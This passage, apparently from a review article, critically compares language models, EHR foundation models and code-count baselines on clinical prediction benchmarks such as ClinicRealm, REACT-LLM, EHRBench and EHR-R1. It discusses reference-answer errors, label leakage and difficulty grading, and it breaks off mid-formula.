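For the first three rows, the researchers took the probabilities that the model assigned to the words "yes" and "no", so the scores reflect graded risks, unlike EHRStruct's. The difference between fine-tuning and embedding is well within the margin of error, but embedding is easier because the large model stays unchanged and a new task only requires a new logistic regression. *ClinicalBench* (2024) found that fine-tuning improved some predictions but not those for readmission.

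### Can GPT-5 beat a model trained on ten patients?

ClinicRealm is the best-known evidence that a language model can predict well from a prompt alone. Zhu and colleagues gave language models up to a week or so of daily values for 17 measurements from MIMIC-IV, with units and normal ranges. They compared the language models with 11 conventional models, each trained once on 8,750 patients and once on ten, five with the outcome and five without. The next table combines GPT-5's results from the 2026 paper with figures for the other models from the preprint, *ClinicRealm* (2024).

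| Model | Training patients | AUROC, death | AUROC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCare (neural network for health records) | 8,750 | 0.943 | 0.823 |
| LSTM (general neural network for sequences) | 8,750 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 8,750 | 0.646 | 0.642 |
| AdaCare | 10 | 0.800 | 0.644 |
| ConCare (neural network for health records) | 10 | 0.726 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5 | None | 0.813 | 0.657 |
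| GPT-4o, with example cases in the prompt | None | 0.860 | 0.627 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with example cases in the prompt | None | 0.840 | 0.739 |

Zhu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.1-Think, a newer open model, and report that it matched or exceeded GPT-5 on this dataset.

The fully trained neural networks are clearly ahead, but the comparison with conventional models trained on ten patients is much less certain. GPT-5 predicted death better than the best of these models by about one point. The test set has only 200 patients, 17 of whom died, so the margin of error is around 12 points either way. The conventional models' results also depend on which ten patients they were trained on. GPT-4o's higher score relied on example cases, although the paper calls it zero-shot. Without them, GPT-4o scored 0.762, below the best ten-patient model.

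XGBoost's AUROC of 0.65 for predicting death in ClinicRealm is oddly low. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and it usually performs well on tables. In REACT-LLM, another benchmark with patients from the same Boston hospital, it predicted death with an AUROC of 0.91 from mostly first-day data, whereas ClinicRealm gave it data from the whole stay. This difference in inputs doesn't obviously explain the gap, so the tree models in ClinicRealm probably received the data in an unsuitable form. The paper's remark that language models come within 10% of "simpler models trained on full datasets" is therefore weak evidence against simple models.

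ClinicRealm's other dataset covers 485 Covid-19 patients from Tongji Hospital (TJH) in China early in the pandemic. GPT-4o scored 0.968 for predicting death, while CatBoost, another decision-tree method, scored 0.994 after training on only ten patients and did no better with the full training set of 140. Patients who died are apparently very easy to tell from those who were discharged when the data include measurements up to the moment of death or discharge.

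For the same patients, GPT-4o could identify who was sicker but gave poor estimates of how long this hospital would keep them. AUROC doesn't capture that weakness. When asked how many more days a patient would stay, GPT-4o was off by 14.6 days on average, even though the average stay in the test set was about seven days. A fully trained neural network was off by 2.1 days, and the best model trained on ten patients was off by 3.2.

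### Worse than guessing on readmission

In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 language models predicted seven outcomes in intensive-care patients from drugs, measurements and other data, mostly from the first 24 hours. They also trained six conventional models on 6,600 patients, deliberately using the models' default settings. The table compares logistic regression, one of the simplest conventional models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the language model that best predicted death.

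| Outcome | Share of patients | Logistic regression | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 14% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| More than one intensive-care stay | 18% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Sepsis | 47% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Acute kidney injury | 55% | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Hospital stay over 14 days | 29% | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 70% | 0.69 | 0.59 |

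No language model had a higher AUROC than the best conventional model for any outcome. However, some of the tasks are questionable. The last task isn't a prediction, because the patient is already in intensive care when the observation window begins. The inputs also include diagnosis codes, which MIMIC's coders assign after the stay.

On readmission, 13 of the 15 language models scored below 0.5, so they would have done better with their rankings reversed. Chance is unlikely to explain so many results in the same direction. A more likely reason is that the task seems to lack the condition in the table for patient 1042, which excludes patients who died in hospital. Wang and colleagues count a readmission if the patient is admitted again within 30 days, and they don't mention this exclusion. More than a quarter of the patients died and so could not be readmitted. A language model that assigns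 the highest readmission risk to the sickest patients would rank many of those who died at the top.

A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Patients who died make up 27.0 / 86.4, or 31%, of those without a readmission. Suppose the model ranks a readmitted patient above one who died in only 20% of pairs, and above a survivor who was not readmitted in 50%, the rate expected by chance. Its AUROC would then be 0.31 × 0.20 + 0.69 × 0.50, or 0.41. The actual scores range from 0.43 to 0.52, which would fit a model with a little skill among the survivors. Logistic regression can learn from the training data that the sickest patients are rarely readmitted, so some of its lead may come from predicting who will die.

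ClinicRealm, by contrast, counts a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. A model therefore scores better if it ranks the sickest patients highest, which may partly explain why GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.59 and 0.74 there.

### Counting codes

The simplest serious alternative to a language model counts how often each kind of code appears in a record. Gao and colleagues group diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories, such as ischaemic heart disease or beta blockers. They count the codes in each category separately for the past year and for all earlier years, which gives 776 numbers per patient. On the morning of 28 March, patient 1042 would have a 1 for pneumonia, diabetes, high blood pressure and each of her two drug groups, and a 0 for almost every other count. A standard model for tabular data then learns which counts are associated with the outcome. The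 counts omit the order of events within a year, and this version also omits laboratory results.

Gao and colleagues compared these counts with two more elaborate methods on eight EHRSHOT outcomes. One was CLMBR, an EHR foundation model trained to predict the next code in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. The other was a multi-agent pipeline in which one language model summarises the record for each outcome and a smaller one, trained on past patients, turns the summary into a prediction.

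When each patient's earliest visit was used, the counting model had the best AUROC on five of the eight outcomes, the pipeline on three and CLMBR on none. Some of these leads mean little, such as the counting model's 0.8440 against the pipeline's 0.8436 for transfer to intensive care. The counting model led most clearly on pancreatic cancer, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.86 for both the pipeline and CLMBR, and an AUPRC of 0.38 against 0.24 for the pipeline. The pipeline's clearest leads in AUROC were on lupus and readmission.

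Hegselmann and colleagues obtained similar results with a richer counting model that also includes laboratory values. It uses gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, while CLMBR and the language model each supply an embedding to a logistic regression. These are the AUROCs when all the training data are available:

| Method | Hospital stays | Laboratory results | New diagnoses | Chest X-rays | Average |
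|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.686 | 0.777 |
| CLMBR | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.707 | 0.713 | 0.769 |
| Language-model embedding | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.769 |
| Embedding and CLMBR together | 0.821 | 0.864 | 0.736 | 0.731 | 0.788 |

The averages are too close to tell which model is best. CLMBR does better here relative to counting than it did for Gao and colleagues, who attached different programs to its embeddings and used different cases. It also had the advantage of training on records from the hospital system that supplied the test, although not on the test patients. The language model matched it without that advantage, but took almost 22 hours to process the benchmark, compared with six minutes for CLMBR.

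Both studies suggest that counting may work so well because recent events contain most of the useful information and their exact order adds little. For four outcomes that Gao and colleagues examined, the five most influential counts all came from the past year. Hegselmann and colleagues kept only the latest entry for each code and found that adding dates to the text didn't help the language model. If this explanation is right, a model that can follow a long history would gain little from that ability.

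Some EHR foundation models instead simulate a patient's future many times, code by code, and report the share of simulations that contain the event. This works badly for rare events. If the true risk is 1% and the model runs 20 simulations, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none of them contains the event and the reported risk is zero. EveryQuery takes the event and the outcome window as input and gives a probability directly. On MIMIC-IV, its average AUROC was 14% higher than that of a simulating model with 20 runs per patient, and it needed about 580 times less computation. On a much smaller dataset, the two were about equal. More simulations would presumably narrow the gap in accuracy but require even more computation.

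### Codes the model has never seen

CLMBR can read only the 26,249 codes in its vocabulary. Hegselmann and colleagues tested it on the records of 387,464 people in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. Only 16% of the 50,702 codes in those records could be translated into CLMBR's vocabulary, and those codes covered a quarter of the recorded events. A language model doesn't have this problem, because it reads a code's description ("type 2 diabetes") rather than the code itself.

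The tasks were to predict death, a hospital stay and 23 diseases over the following year. The language-model embeddings had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.736 for CLMBR and 0.708 for the counting model. The language model was significantly better than CLMBR on six of the 25 tasks and never significantly worse. When the researchers hid all the codes that CLMBR couldn't read, the language model's average fell to 0.743, so about half of its small lead came from the extra codes. CLMBR lost remarkably little by missing three-quarters of the events.

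The counting model was the best at predicting hospital stays, scoring 0.709 against 0.698 for the language model. Its average was lowered by the 23 diseases, where it scored 0.634 against 0.743. Hegselmann and colleagues think gradient boosting worked poorly for such rare outcomes. They didn't test a logistic regression on the counts in this comparison, so the low score may be due to the learning method rather than the counts.

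### Notes and tables together

Doctors' notes contain information that the tables lack, and a language model can read both. Ravichandran and colleagues converted the measurements to text, put them before the notes and fine-tuned several models on the combined text. Using both sources, the best models predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.93. One of them, ModernBERT, scored 0.89 with measurements alone and 0.87 with notes alone. A conventional system with separate components for numbers and text scored 0.90.

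Their second task was to predict which of about 1,500 German kidney transplant patients would lose the new kidney within 360 days. The comparison was a gradient boosting model that doctors are evaluating in a clinical study:

| Input | Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Gradient boosting | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Tables | Five language models | 0.86–0.88 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Tables and notes | Five language models | 0.89–0.90 | 0.40–0.47 |

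Ravichandran and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the gradient boosting system, but the gain came from the notes, which the gradient boosting system doesn't use. With the same kind of input, every language model did slightly worse than gradient boosting. A fairer test would add an embedding of the notes to the gradient boosting model. The differences are also small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

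Without fine-tuning, a model can predict less accurately when its prompt includes both sources than when it includes only the better one. In ClinicRealm, GPT-5 predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.66 from the tables and 0.86 from the discharge summary, but only 0.74 from both together. Adding the tables seems to have made it use the summary less effectively. The models that Ravichandran and colleagues fine-tuned could learn from thousands of examples how much weight to give each source.

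### When is a language model worth using?

The case for language models is strongest when few patients have known outcomes. With eight patients who had the outcome and eight who didn't, Hegselmann and colleagues found that language-model embeddings significantly beat the counting model on eight of 15 tasks and never did significantly worse. With 64 of each, the embeddings did better on one task and worse on two. A hospital could quickly collect 64 cases of a common outcome such as readmission, but collecting that many for a rare disease may take years. EHRSHOT's training set has only 62 positive cases for coeliac disease.

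Zhu and colleagues also recommend language models for new diseases, where little data exists yet. The recommendation is plausible, although CatBoost needed only ten patients to beat GPT-4o on Covid-19, their own example of a new disease. XGBoost, however, scored just 0.63 with the same number, and a hospital with ten patients could not reliably tell in advance which program to trust.

If a hospital's records contain unfamiliar codes, that is a good reason to use embeddings rather than a foundation model with a fixed vocabulary. It is a weaker reason to avoid models based on code counts, because a hospital can count its own codes whatever they are called. If the records include notes, it makes sense to use a language model in some form, preferably one trained to combine the notes with the tables.

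If a hospital has only tabular data but knows the outcomes of many past patients, a model based on code counts is the sensible first choice. It is about as accurate as the alternatives, runs on an ordinary computer and lets a doctor see which codes raised a patient's predicted risk. Training on local patients also tends to bring its probabilities close to the local rates, which matters when the hospital uses a risk cut-off to decide when to act.

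The language models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest ones may well predict better from a prompt alone. Better medical knowledge would help them rank patients, but the prompt would still have to include how often the particular hospital readmits people and how long it keeps them.

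## What counts as the right diagnosis or treatment in these tests?

In most of these tests, the right diagnosis is a code that the hospital entered for billing, and the right treatment is one that the patient received. Some benchmark builders also check these entries against the medical literature, but they rarely ask doctors what the best answer would have been. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict what usually appears in hospital records. These records partly reflect good medicine, but they also contain doctors' mistakes and coders' omissions.

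### Four answers for one patient

A reference answer can come from the codes in a record, the treatments that the patient received, a knowledge base or guideline, or a panel of physicians, and all four can disagree. Suppose that patient 1042, in the third stay described earlier, has atrial fibrillation, a stroke-risk score of 6 and a stomach ulcer that bled two days before she arrived. The doctors mention the ulcer in their notes, but the coder overlooks it. An old letter lists warfarin, an anticoagulant (blood thinner) that she stopped taking months ago, and the coder enters it as current. In hospital she gets metoprolol, which slows the heart, but no anticoagulant. The treatment counted as right for her atrial fibrillation could therefore depend on which source the test uses.

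| Source | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | The anticoagulant she already takes | Z79.01, long-term use of anticoagulants |
| Treatments received | Metoprolol alone | The drug table |
| Knowledge base or guideline | An anticoagulant, such as apixaban | Atrial fibrillation and a score of 6 |
| Physician panel | Metoprolol now, apixaban in about a week | The notes about the ulcer |

A guideline would allow for the ulcer too, but only if somebody applied it to the notes as well as the tables. The tables don't show why she got no anticoagulant, and they would look the same if the doctors had forgotten it. In that case a model that recommended apixaban would be right, but a test based on the drugs she received would still mark it wrong.

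A physician panel's answer is usually the best standard for judging a model. But physicians' time is expensive, so benchmarks in which they write or check every question typically have only a few hundred questions.

### How EHRBench makes a question

*EHRBench* (Xie, Han and colleagues, KDD 2026) describes an automated method that combines what a hospital recorded with what the medical literature supports. The records come from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and PROMOTE, a private collection from Emory University, where most of the team works. Models are less likely to have seen PROMOTE in training. The method uses only hospital stays with at least five diagnoses and three treatments.

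1. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical language model, reads the diagnoses and treatments from a stay and proposes relations between them, such as "insulin treats hyperglycaemia" (high blood sugar). It also picks two unrelated events from the stay as background, such as a tracheostomy. This step produced 465,748 candidate relations.
2. A program looks up each relation in SemMedDB, a database of statements that software extracted from the abstracts of medical papers. It keeps the relation if the database supports it and contains nothing that contradicts it.
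3. The language model proposes wrong answers, called distractors, such as magnesium sulfate for the insulin question. The program adds more from other patients' records.
4. The program deletes any distractor that SemMedDB links to the patient's listed conditions, because it might also be a right answer. It drops the question if fewer than three distractors remain.
5. Each surviving relation becomes up to 16 questions. Four have four options, five have five options, six have six options, and one is open-ended.

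The result is 960,067 questions, but they come from only 62,786 relations. On average, each relation appears in about 15 versions that differ in wording, order or number of options.

SemMedDB itself contains many errors. Its statements come from SemRep, a program that combines linguistic rules with a large medical thesaurus (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues, 2020, *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*). *SemaTyP*, a study of drug discovery, cites a precision of 73% and a recall of 55%, which means that about one in four extracted statements is wrong and the program misses almost half of those it should find. *A semantic relationship mining method among disorders, genes, and drugs* reports a higher precision for SemMedDB, between 83% and 86% depending on the query method.

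The wrong statements do limited harm, because a relation must also have come from a real patient's record. The gaps probably matter more. When Xie and colleagues checked 225 rejected relations by hand, they judged 24% of them clinically plausible. If that rate holds for all of the roughly 403,000 rejected candidates, the method discarded about 97,000 plausible relations, more than it kept. They deliberately accepted this loss to make the remaining answers more reliable, but it also biases the benchmark towards pairs that are well documented in the literature, which language models are most likely to know.

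The same gaps can leave a valid answer among the distractors. If 5% of the distractors that pass the filter were correct, 23% of six-option questions, which have five distractors each, would have more than one right answer (1 − 0.95⁵).

### Three tasks and 31 models

Let *D*ₙ be the set of diagnoses that the hospital coded in a patient's stay number *n*, and *T*ₙ the set of treatments. Let *S* be the events that the model sees. The three tasks are then:

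| Task | Given | Predict | Example from patient 1042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | *S* ⊆ *D*ₙ \ {*d*} | *d* ∈ *D*ₙ | Pneumonia and high blood pressure → type 2 diabetes |
| Treatment | *S* ⊆ *D*ₙ | *t* ∈ *T*ₙ | Pneumonia and type 2 diabetes → ceftriaxone |
| Prognosis | *S* ⊆ *D*ₙ ∪ *T*ₙ | *d* ∈ *D*ₙ₊₁ | Diabetes, high blood pressure and metformin → acute kidney failure in the next stay |

In the diagnosis task, for example, *S* contains some of the diagnoses from the stay but not *d*, the diagnosis the model has to find. Patient 1042's stays have too few entries to qualify for EHRBench, so the examples only illustrate the format. In the actual questions, *S* always consists of the condition or treatment in the relation and the two background events.

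Xie and colleagues gave 31 models 81,000 multiple-choice questions each. Random guessing would score about 21%. GPT-5.2 did best with 70.91%.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Prognosis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 80.1% | 60.6% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.9% | 80.1% | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.3% | 80.5% | 58.5% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4% | 79.1% | 54.4% | 67.3% |
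| Qwen3-32B | 68.0% | 77.3% | 55.0% | 66.8% |
| m1-32B (medical) | 63.1% | 74.8% | 51.7% | 63.2% |
| Med42-8B (medical) | 33.5% | 45.5% | 30.4% | 36.5% |
| Mean of all 31 models | 55.0% | 69.3% | 46.7% | 57.0% |

The top models had similar scores. GPT-5.2 scored only 1.5 points higher than GPT-4.1, which came out eight months earlier. In a separate test, more reasoning also helped little, raising GPT-5-mini's score from 66.0% at the minimal setting to 69.9% at the highest, which used three times as many tokens. But extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score by 23 points in the spreadsheet test described earlier. The difference suggests that EHRBench scores depend mostly on whether a model has already learned that two things are associated.

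Xie and colleagues conclude that medical training doesn't reliably improve performance. Four of the five medical models scored lower than the general models they were built from, and the fifth, Doctor-R1-8B, scored only 0.2 points higher. Part of the gap comes from formatting. Med42-8B scored 12 points below Llama-3-8B, but about 25% of its answers were unreadable, compared with 2.5% for Llama. Among readable answers, Med42-8B got 49% right and Llama 50%. Another medical model, m1-7B, is still about 10 points behind its general counterpart when only readable answers are counted, so the conclusion holds for some models.

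### What do the questions leave out?

A doctor usually makes a diagnosis from symptoms, an examination and test results. EHRBench's diagnosis task gives the model no laboratory values or examination findings, and includes symptoms only if somebody coded them. The model has to guess one billing code from others. Xie and colleagues give the example of inferring chronic kidney disease from type 2 diabetes and diabetic nephropathy. Diabetic nephropathy is kidney damage caused by diabetes, so a model could get this right from the meaning of the term alone. In 1.4% of the diagnosis questions, the correct answer is in the category of malaise and fatigue, which a doctor would normally investigate further before making a diagnosis.

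The treatment questions leave out most of what makes prescribing difficult, because the filter that ensures a single right answer also removes many of the choices that doctors find hard. In patient 1042's second stay, the hard part is choosing insulin over metformin. But SemMedDB presumably links metformin to diabetes, so the filter would delete it from the options, and the model would choose between insulin and drugs that don't treat diabetes.

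The method also can't produce a question whose right answer is no treatment. Xie and colleagues mention anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation as a typical treatment decision. Patient 1042 didn't get one in her third stay, so her record could produce a question about metoprolol but not about whether she needs an anticoagulant. The largest group of treatment questions, about 11%, concerns a category of bowel disorders that includes constipation. A model that knows which drugs are laxatives could answer many of these without considering the patient.

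Xie and colleagues ran several checks that partly answer such objections. They tested programs that pick the option closest in meaning to the question. The best, PubMedBERT, scored 32.8% on six-option questions, compared with 66.8% for GPT-5.2. This shows that matching similar terms isn't enough, but a model could still succeed by recalling familiar pairs. A more demanding comparison would be a program that picks the option most often recorded alongside the listed conditions in other patients.

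Xie and colleagues also varied the number of background events. Qwen3-32B scored 46.9% with two or four events and 46.7% with six. They take this as evidence that their conclusions don't depend on how much of the record a model sees, and the ranking of the six models they tested stayed the same. But the result also suggests that the rest of the patient's record has little bearing on the answer. Leaving out the background events would test this more directly. Oddly, Qwen3-32B scored about 24 points higher, 71.3%, on questions with four options in the main test.

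Xie and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on which model wrote the questions, by having three medical models write questions about the same 400 patients. Qwen3-8B scored 66.9% on the questions by HuatuoGPT-o1-8B but 56.1% and 56.9% on the other two sets. The ranking of the tested models changed little, so EHRBench seems more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often a model is right. Rewording the questions and reordering the options also had little effect. Qwen2.5-32B chose the same answer in every version for 88% of the questions.

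### Predicting the next entry

*EHR-R1* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the patient's record as the answer key without checking it against the literature. Its benchmark, EHR-Bench, is unrelated to EHRBench and contains about 21,000 test cases from MIMIC-IV, spread over 42 tasks. Eighteen tasks are yes-or-no predictions, such as death or readmission. In the other 24, called decision-making tasks, the model reads up to 24 hours of a patient's record and predicts what the next entry contains. If that entry is a prescription, the right answer is what the doctor prescribed.

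An entry can contain several items, so Liao and colleagues score the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Patient 1042's first stay has codes for pneumonia, type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure. If a model lists pneumonia, diabetes, heart failure and anaemia, its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.57. The next table gives F1 multiplied by 100. EHR-R1-72B is a version of Qwen2.5-72B that Liao and colleagues trained on the records of other MIMIC-IV patients.

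| Next entry | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-R1 | EHR-R1-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes at discharge | 18 | 28 | 21 | 41 |
| The same diagnoses in broad categories | 28 | 45 | 35 | 57 |
| Emergency department diagnosis codes | 26 | 23 | 25 | 43 |
| Prescribed drugs | 45 | 34 | 32 | 86 |
| Prescribed drugs in broad groups | 27 | 40 | 23 | 79 |
| Drugs taken before an emergency visit | 32 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
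| Type of routine measurement, such as weight | 6 | 16 | 1 | 92 |
| Mean of all 24 tasks | 32 | 35 | 30 | 67 |

For each question, the general models chose from a list of up to 100 names that included the right ones, whereas EHR-R1 had to produce the names itself. Even without this help, EHR-R1 did much better on most tasks, but the pattern of its gains suggests that it mainly learned this hospital's habits. Its lead is largest in predicting which routine measurement staff will enter next, where medical knowledge is of little use. It has almost no lead in predicting which drugs patients took before they came to the emergency department, where the answer depends less on the hospital.

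Training EHR-R1 to reason about records, which Liao and colleagues emphasise, contributed only a small part of the gain in their comparison. Training the original Qwen2.5-72B on records without written reasoning raised its average F1 from 33 to 60, and adding the reasoning raised it to 64.

GPT-4o wrote the reasoning examples. For each one, it was given a patient's history and the recorded answer, and it explained how the history led to that answer. Medical experts rated 100 of the explanations, with an average above 4 out of 5, but they were told to treat the final diagnosis or treatment as correct. The ratings therefore measure how well the explanations support the recorded answers, not whether those answers were medically sound.

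A second test in the paper shows how much a score depends on the choice of reference answer. It uses patients who had one of four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. The models had to name the main disease and also list all the diagnosis codes for the same patients:

| Model | Main disease | All diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|
| EHR-R1-72B | 89 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88 | 26 |
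| GPT-OSS-120B | 88 | 24 |

DeepSeek-R1 was almost as good as EHR-R1 at recognising the disease but clearly worse at reproducing the list of codes. A model can therefore score low on coded diagnoses even when it would have told the doctor what was wrong with the patient. Recognising the disease is the easier task, since only four diseases are possible, but it is closer to what a doctor needs to know.

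### When the record is wrong

Hospitals use codes mainly for billing, and the codes can differ from what the doctors believed. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide for people who build prediction models, lists several common faults. Coders may leave out a disease or record a more serious one than the patient had. They may also code a disease that the doctors considered and then ruled out. Emergency department codes may cover only the complaint that brought the patient in, while inpatient codes often include long-standing diseases.

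Patient 1042's tables contain an omission of this kind. Her first stay has a code for high blood pressure, but her second, three weeks later, doesn't, though she probably still had the condition. A model that listed high blood pressure among her diagnoses for the second stay would lose points for it.

Exact matching creates further errors. ICD has separate codes for type 2 diabetes without complications and type 2 diabetes with chronic kidney disease. In EHR-Bench, a model that picks the wrong one gets no credit, even if the right choice depends on how a doctor worded the discharge letter. Grouping codes into broad categories reduces this problem, which may be one reason Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 28 to 45.

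Some diseases have no code because nobody diagnosed them. If a patient had a haemoglobin A1c of 8.1% but no diagnosis of diabetes, a model that pointed out the likely diabetes would be useful, but a test based on codes would count this as a false alarm. Using recorded treatments as the correct answers has the same weakness. A prescription may have been a mistake, or standard practice that doctors have since abandoned. MIMIC-III, for example, contains treatments from as early as 2001.

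The error rate varies with the disease, the hospital and the period, so no single correction works for every benchmark. If 10% of the reference answers were wrong, a doctor who is always right would score 90%. A model trained on the same hospital's records could score higher if the errors followed a pattern, because it could learn to repeat them. This is a reason for caution about EHR-R1's large lead, although the size of any such effect is unknown.

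EHRBench's literature check can reject a treatment that makes no sense for the recorded disease, such as one entered for the wrong patient. But it can't detect that a disease is missing from the record, or that a usually suitable drug was wrong for the particular patient. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the answers for EHRStruct, which avoids copying the hospital's errors but can introduce the model's own.

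### How late codes give away the answer

Diagnosis codes cause a different problem, called label leakage, when they are part of the model's input. Coders assign them after the hospital stay, so the codes can reveal the outcome that the model has to predict.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how well such codes predict death in hospital. They used 422,534 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, 2% of which ended in death. They trained three conventional models to predict death from the diagnosis codes of the same stay, without vital signs, laboratory values or drugs. Logistic regression still reached an AUROC of 0.976, higher than that of published models that also used much of the rest of the record.

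This is because some codes were strongly associated with death: the odds were about 220 times as high for patients with a code for cardiac arrest, 113 times for brain death and 98 times for palliative care. A warning that relies on a code for brain death comes too late for doctors to act on.

Deleting the obvious codes wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model can also pick up many weak clues from a finished list of diagnoses. In XGBoost, one of the models, a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff tend to record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code may be a sign of survival.

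The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same hospital stay, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs, even though the documentation for both versions of MIMIC warns against it. REACT-LLM, discussed in the previous section, also included such codes.

Tests of treatment decisions can leak in a similar way. Patient 1042 received ceftriaxone on 2 March, but the coder assigned the pneumonia code after she left on 6 March. A question that lists pneumonia and asks the model to choose a drug leaves out the hardest part of the doctor's decision on 2 March, which was to work out from the patient's symptoms and test results whether she had pneumonia. EHRBench's treatment questions have this form, so they test only the choice of a drug for a known disease.

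Liao and colleagues took more care over timing. MIMIC-IV gives no time for diagnosis codes, so they placed the discharge diagnoses one minute before the patient left hospital and the emergency diagnoses one minute before the patient left the emergency department. This keeps the codes out of predictions made earlier in the stay. The codes still appear slightly too soon, because coders haven't finished their work when the patient is discharged. Liao and colleagues also moved the patient's main complaint from the discharge record to admission. The complaint was known at admission, but its wording may reflect what the doctors learned later.

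Drug orders can also leak the answer, because the same order may appear in several tables. Liao and colleagues hid pharmacy information to prevent this. Even so, EHR-R1 predicted the exact names of prescribed drugs better than their broad groups, with an F1 of 86 against 79, and GPT-4o showed the same pattern. This is unexpected because broad categories should be easier to predict, as they were for diagnoses. The models may have copied drug names that were still visible elsewhere in the record, but the two tasks may also contain different cases, so the scores don't prove a leak.

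To prevent leakage, Ramadan and colleagues recommend setting the prediction time in advance and using only data that the record system had stored by then. They warn against relying on the "present on admission" flag that American hospitals attach to diagnosis codes, because coders add it after assigning the code. Codes from earlier stays are safer if nobody has revised them since.

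## How do benchmarks grade difficulty, and do the grades hold?

Graded questions can show where a model starts to fail, but only if the higher grades are harder. Most of the grades in these benchmarks only partly meet that condition. The clearest results come from tests that change only one thing about a question, for example by adding rows to a table.

The comparison below includes two more benchmarks. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tests decisions in pregnancy care, and *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has agents do a physician's work in a test record system.

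| Basis of the grade | Benchmark | Do scores match the grade? |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thinking | EHRStruct | Often not |
| Size of the table | Klang and colleagues' test | Yes for rows, hardly for columns |
| Number of answer options | EHRBench | Yes, but guessing explains about 40% of the drop |
| Number of records needed | FHIR-AgentBench | Unclear |
| Number of steps | PhysicianBench | Unclear, because it depends on the agent |
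| Length of history | ObGynLongBench | Partly |

### Understanding and reasoning

Yang and colleagues grade EHRStruct's tasks by "reasoning complexity", from understanding, where the answer is already in the table, up to reasoning. But models don't always score lower on the tasks graded as harder. On the Synthea data, Gemini 2.5 scored 58 on one of the filtering tasks, which are graded as understanding, and 100 on both arithmetic tasks, which are graded as reasoning. If a cross counts as zero, four of the 11 general models averaged higher on the five reasoning tasks that need only the table than on the two filtering tasks.

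Scores depend more on the particular task than on its level. DeepSeek-V3 scored 8 on counting and 90 on addition, although both are reasoning tasks. Gemini 2.5 scored 98 at finding values above a limit and 58 at finding values below one. The second set may have had more matching patients to miss.

The printed Synthea scores don't support Yang and colleagues' claim that performance on the medical tasks "drops even further" on reasoning. Scores range from 51 to 55 for identifying codes, the only understanding task, and from 53 to 59 for predicting death, a reasoning task. Only three general models have a printed score for identifying codes, compared with seven for predicting death.

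### More rows, more records

Table size is a better grade of difficulty, at least when counted in rows, because each row adds a decision. But in Klang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at filtering when it wrote Python code. The number of rows therefore matters much less for a model that can run a program than for one that reads the table itself.

The number of records should matter for the same reason, but other features of FHIR-AgentBench's questions make its effect hard to see. When the patient has no matching entry, even a failed search can produce the right answer. And an agent that doesn't follow the link from a prescription to the drug's name will fail whether the patient has one prescription or fifty. A cleaner test would ask agents the same question about patients with few matching records and patients with many.

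### Counting steps

Liu and colleagues write that PhysicianBench's tasks require an average of 27 tool calls each. The number of calls that agents actually made varied widely, with averages from 16 to 42 per task:

| Agent | Average tool calls | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.9 | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 42.4 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.2 | 29% |
| Grok-4.20 | 16.7 | 5% |

Agents that made almost the same number of calls had very different success rates. Extra calls can also reflect more careful work. On the tasks where GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, it also made markedly more calls.

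The number of checkpoints would be a better measure of a task's length because it is the same for every agent. The 100 tasks have 670 checkpoints, or 6.7 each on average. If all checkpoints were equally hard and independent, GPT-5.5 would have to pass each one 89% of the time to complete 46% of tasks (0.89^6.7 ≈ 0.46). At that rate, it would complete about 70% of tasks with three checkpoints and 25% of tasks with twelve. But the checkpoints aren't independent, because an early mistake often spoils the written plan as well.

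### Four, five or six options

In EHRBench, the average accuracy of the 31 models falls from 62.3% on questions with four answer options to 56.7% with five and 52.0% with six. Xie and colleagues take this decline as evidence that the number of options controls difficulty, but part of the decline occurs because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more options.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and guesses at random among *n* options on the rest. Its accuracy *A* is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*, and solving for *s* gives the usual correction for guessing:

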